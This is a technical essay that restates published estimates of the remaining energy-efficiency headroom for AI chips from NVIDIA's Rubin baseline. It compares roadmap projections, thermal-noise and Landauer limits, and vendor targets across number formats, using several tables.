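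The power figure is less certain. At Hot Chips, NVIDIA presented Rubin's main specifications for a 100-megawatt site instead of a single GPU, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports two default settings for the chip, 2,300 watts for the highest performance and 1,800 watts for the best performance per watt. The restated figures use 2,300 watts because a peak rate should be paired with the highest power setting. At that power, Rubin performs 1.52 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, or one per 66 femtojoules, and the ceiling is 309x higher.

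The headroom is somewhat smaller at 1,800 watts. Chu and colleagues write that the higher setting increases a rack's power by 20% and its performance by much less. The 1,800-watt setting must therefore deliver more than five sixths of the peak rate, which puts the headroom between about 240x and 290x.

Using NVIDIA's sparse rate of 50 quadrillion operations per second would reduce the headroom to 216x. Chu and colleagues say programmers mostly ignored sparsity on older chips because it reduced accuracy. Rubin instead detects zeros while it runs. The gain depends on how many it detects, so the dense rate is a safer baseline.

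AMD's rival chip would give a similar result. AMD lists the MI455X at 40.3 quadrillion operations per second at FP4, 20.1 quadrillion at FP8 and 5 quadrillion at FP16. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) confirms that the FP4 rate is dense, but notes that AMD hasn't disclosed the chip's power draw, which probably exceeds 2 kilowatts. The headroom would be 233x at 2 kilowatts and larger at higher power.

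### How a newer baseline uses up headroom

The next table recalculates the headroom from Rubin, using each exchange rate and each of the chip's three main formats.

| Exchange rate | Rubin at FP16 | Rubin at FP8 | Rubin at FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 169x | 154x | 309x |
| Linear | 680x | 309x | 309x |
| None | 2,700x | 620x | 309x |

At FP16 with the quadratic rate, four years of new chips have reduced the headroom only from 207x to 169x. If 16-bit efficiency had kept growing at the 40% a year that Epoch AI reported for leading chips in 2024, only about 54x would remain. At FP4, headroom has shrunk faster, from 564x above the first Blackwell in 2024 to 439x above Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and 309x above Rubin in 2026. It fell by almost half in two years, although part of the drop came from devoting more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic.

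The newer Rubin has 309x left, more than the 207x published for the older H100, because the published figure relies on the quadratic conversion. That conversion treats the H100 as if it could perform 2.3 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, 1.5 times what Rubin actually achieves. Real chips save less energy from shorter number formats than the conversion predicts, so the 207x already includes a saving that chipmakers haven't made.

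According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has 336 billion transistors and a clock speed of 2.38 GHz, which gives about 22,800 transistors for every 4-bit operation per cycle. The quadratic rule divides the H100's 148,000 transistors per 16-bit operation by 16, which gives only 9,250. If a tenth of the transistors on each chip switch in every cycle, the energy per switch fell from 48 attojoules on the H100 to 29 on Rubin, a 1.7x improvement. But Rubin needs 2.5 times as many switches per 4-bit operation as the rule assigns to the H100, which more than cancels that improvement. Rubin needs the extra switches because shorter numbers shrink a multiplier much more than the memory, wiring and control circuits around it.

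### Converting the other estimates

The roadmap estimates are for the energy of a switching event, so converting them requires assuming that future chips will need as many switches per operation as Rubin, and deciding how far along the roadmap Rubin already is. The 2022 roadmap starts at 3 nm, the process Rubin uses. If Rubin is therefore placed at the start, all of the 2x that Frank and Edwards found on the roadmap remains, as does their 8x to the thermal-noise limit. But if the same factors are applied to the H100's 48 attojoules per switch, Rubin, at 29 attojoules, has only 1.2x and 4.8x left.

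IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update* projected that switching energy would fall by about 11% in each of five steps. If Rubin's process is one step along, the remaining four steps would reduce switching energy by a factor of 1.6.

Under the 2022 roadmap, speed per unit area could also rise 14.6x by 2037, but Frank and Edwards note that a GPU that now draws 700 watts would then draw about 5,600. If heat output is held constant, the gain is 2.03x, the same as the gain in energy efficiency.

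Most of the thousandfold gain that Dally described for the past decade has no equivalent on this basis. Continuing his four sources of improvement from Rubin would give 8x to 22x, but two of them, 2-bit numbers and more sparsity, can't raise dense 4-bit throughput. The other two, lower instruction overhead and better manufacturing, would together give 2x to 2.8x. Dally's future directions also include dividing calculations into better blocks to cut memory energy, and improving the circuits for memory and communication. Those gains would come on top of the 2x to 2.8x.

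For the Landauer limit, Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, since two 8-bit numbers go in, one comes out and the intermediate steps erase a little more. By the same reasoning, a 4-bit operation would erase about five. The limit is then 6 × 10¹⁹ FP4 operations per joule, or 3.9 million times Rubin's efficiency. This multiple is higher than the published one because Forethought's baseline of 10¹³ operations per joule was generous. Even Rubin, released a year later, reaches only 7.6 × 10¹² at 8 bits without sparsity.

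| Estimate | Kind | Metric | Baseline | Precision | Boundary | Technologies allowed | Published | Restated from Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE, to 2034 | Projection | Energy per switching | 2020 process | None | Gate | CMOS | 1.8x | 1.6x |
| Frank and Edwards, to 2037 | Projection | Energy per switching | 2022 process | None | Gate and wire | CMOS | 2x | 1.2x to 2x |
| Frank and Edwards, thermal noise | Ceiling | Energy per switching | 2022 process | None | Gate and wire | CMOS | 8x | 5x to 8x |
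| Dally's record, continued | Extrapolation | Peak speed per chip | K20X | 32 bits, then 8 | Chip | CMOS | 1,000x per decade | 2x to 2.8x |
| Ho and colleagues | Ceiling | FLOP/J | H100 | FP4, converted to FP16 | Arithmetic unit against whole chip | Irreversible digital CMOS | 207x | 309x |
| AMD, 2030 | Target | Weighted performance per watt | 2024 rack | Mixed | Rack | Any | 20x | Not convertible |
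| Kaarsberg and Shankar | Target | Three metrics | No chip named | None | Device to software | Any | 1,000x | Not convertible |
| Chen and colleagues | Target | "Intelligence per joule" | No chip named | None | Whole system | Any | 1,000x | Not convertible |
| Frank and Edwards, reversible | Simulation | Energy per switching | 2022 process | None | Gate and wire | Reversible CMOS | about 5,000x | Not convertible |
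| Jelinčič and colleagues | Simulation | Energy per image | A GPU | None | Chip | Probabilistic hardware | 10,000x | Not convertible |
| Forethought | Ceiling | FLOP/J | 10¹³ FLOP/J | FP8 | Arithmetic only | Any irreversible logic | 3,000,000x | 3,900,000x |

The 309x estimate for Rubin still compares an ideal arithmetic unit with a whole chip. For the H100, counting only the energy of present-day arithmetic reduced the estimate from 207x to between 44x and 150x. The same correction isn't possible for Rubin because NVIDIA's specifications don't separate arithmetic from data movement. The 309x figure therefore probably overstates the headroom for a complete chip.

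Widening the boundary to a whole site changes the estimate surprisingly little. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site reaches 1.4 × 10¹³ dense FP4 operations per joule, which would leave 336x of headroom. But the site has 40,000 GPUs, so each gets 2,500 watts, which must also cover its share of processors, networking and cooling. If every GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per GPU would be left for the rest. The site rating probably combines peak speed with a lower power setting. If so, it understates the energy needed to run at that speed.

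### Estimates that don't convert

The Department of Energy's 1,000x goal has no fixed starting chip, and the EES2 pledge doesn't specify a number format. The H100 is a plausible starting point because it came out in 2022, the year the department announced the goal. Progress since then depends on how one counts it.

| Comparison | Gain from the H100 to Rubin | Left of the 1,024x |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit with 16-bit | 1.2x | 830x |
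| 8-bit with 8-bit | 2.7x | 380x |
| 16-bit with 4-bit | 10.8x | 95x |

Keeping pace with the goal required a 4x improvement over those four years. AI chips are therefore well behind schedule at 16 bits, but well ahead if gains from shorter number formats count. This range covers only hardware, while the goal also includes software, so a single restated figure would suggest more precision than the goal has.

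AMD's 20x target can't be restated on the common basis because its index also includes memory and network bandwidth and assumes a changing mix of number formats. Chen and colleagues' "intelligence per joule" can't be restated either, because it has no unit.

The figures for reversible and probabilistic hardware cannot be converted, for physical reasons. Reversible CMOS has no advantage left at roughly the H100's power density, and Rubin's power density is higher still, because it draws more than three times the H100's power with two main dies, each about the size of the H100's. The sampling chip that Jelinčič and colleagues propose has no count of floating-point operations, so the only fair comparison is the energy each machine needs to produce the same images.

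### The ladder from 2x to 3,000,000x

Taken together, the published estimates imply about 2x of improvement left on the roadmap, another 4x before thermal noise interferes, another 25x under the assumptions of Ho and colleagues, and another 16,000x to the Landauer limit. These factors multiply to roughly 3,000,000x, but their baselines differ. The 2x and 4x start from a 2022 logic gate, the 207x from Ho and colleagues starts from the H100 at 16 bits, and the 3,000,000x starts from a round number for 8-bit arithmetic. The product is therefore a rough guide to the gaps and doesn't measure the headroom from any one chip.

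To put the estimates on one basis, the next table expresses the energy of one 4-bit operation as a number of events multiplied by the energy of each. An event is one transistor switching, including its share of the wires, or, for the Landauer limit, one bit being erased. The first three rows use Rubin's estimated switch count, and the roadmap and thermal-noise rows use the lower of the two conversions given earlier.

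| Level | Energy per event | Events per FP4 operation | Headroom above Rubin | Step from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 29 aJ | 2,300 | 1x | |
| End of the roadmap | 24 aJ | 2,300 | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| Thermal noise | 6 aJ | 2,300 | 4.8x | 4x |
| Ho and colleagues | 0.7 aJ | 300 | 309x | 64x |
| Landauer limit | 0.003 aJ | 5 | 3,900,000x | 13,000x |

Placing Rubin at the start of the roadmap instead makes the four steps 2x, 4x, 39x and 13,000x. Either way, most of the distance comes from differences in what each estimate assumes designers can change. In the table, the Landauer limit is 6.5 orders of magnitude beyond the end of the roadmap, and only about 0.9 of those, a factor of eight, come from direct disagreement about how conventional CMOS can work.

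The roadmap and thermal noise estimates differ by a factor of 4, mainly because the roadmap is a projection and thermal noise sets an upper limit. Where noise becomes a problem depends on engineering judgement, but that judgement affects the size of the gap more than the reason for it.

The two teams' real disagreement is about the energy of each switch, which accounts for a factor of about eight in the 64x step. The rest comes from the number of switches. If Frank and Edwards are right about the energy and designers still reduce the number of switches to 300, the headroom above Rubin is about 37x.

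The other factor, of almost eight, comes from needing fewer switches per operation, which is a difference of scope. This factor is the more believable of the two because Rubin's 2,300 switches already fall within the range of 30 to 3,000 that Ho and colleagues consider possible for an ideal chip. A designer could move towards 300 by removing circuits for other formats and sharing control logic among more multipliers, but the chip would be less flexible.

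The 13,000x step to the Landauer limit mostly reflects which technologies are counted. About 210x of it comes from reducing the energy of each event to the minimum, which conventional CMOS can't do. Forethought presents the limit as a physical bound on irreversible computing in general, so the two estimates are compatible.

The remaining 60x comes from counting five erased bits instead of 300 transistor switches. The number of erased bits depends on how the circuit multiplies. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues use as their model has 64 gates if each full adder is built from five simple gates and each half adder from two. If every gate erased one bit per operation, the Landauer limit would be about 310,000x above Rubin. To reach 3,900,000x, the circuit would have to avoid erasing most of its intermediate results, which is already a step towards reversible computing.
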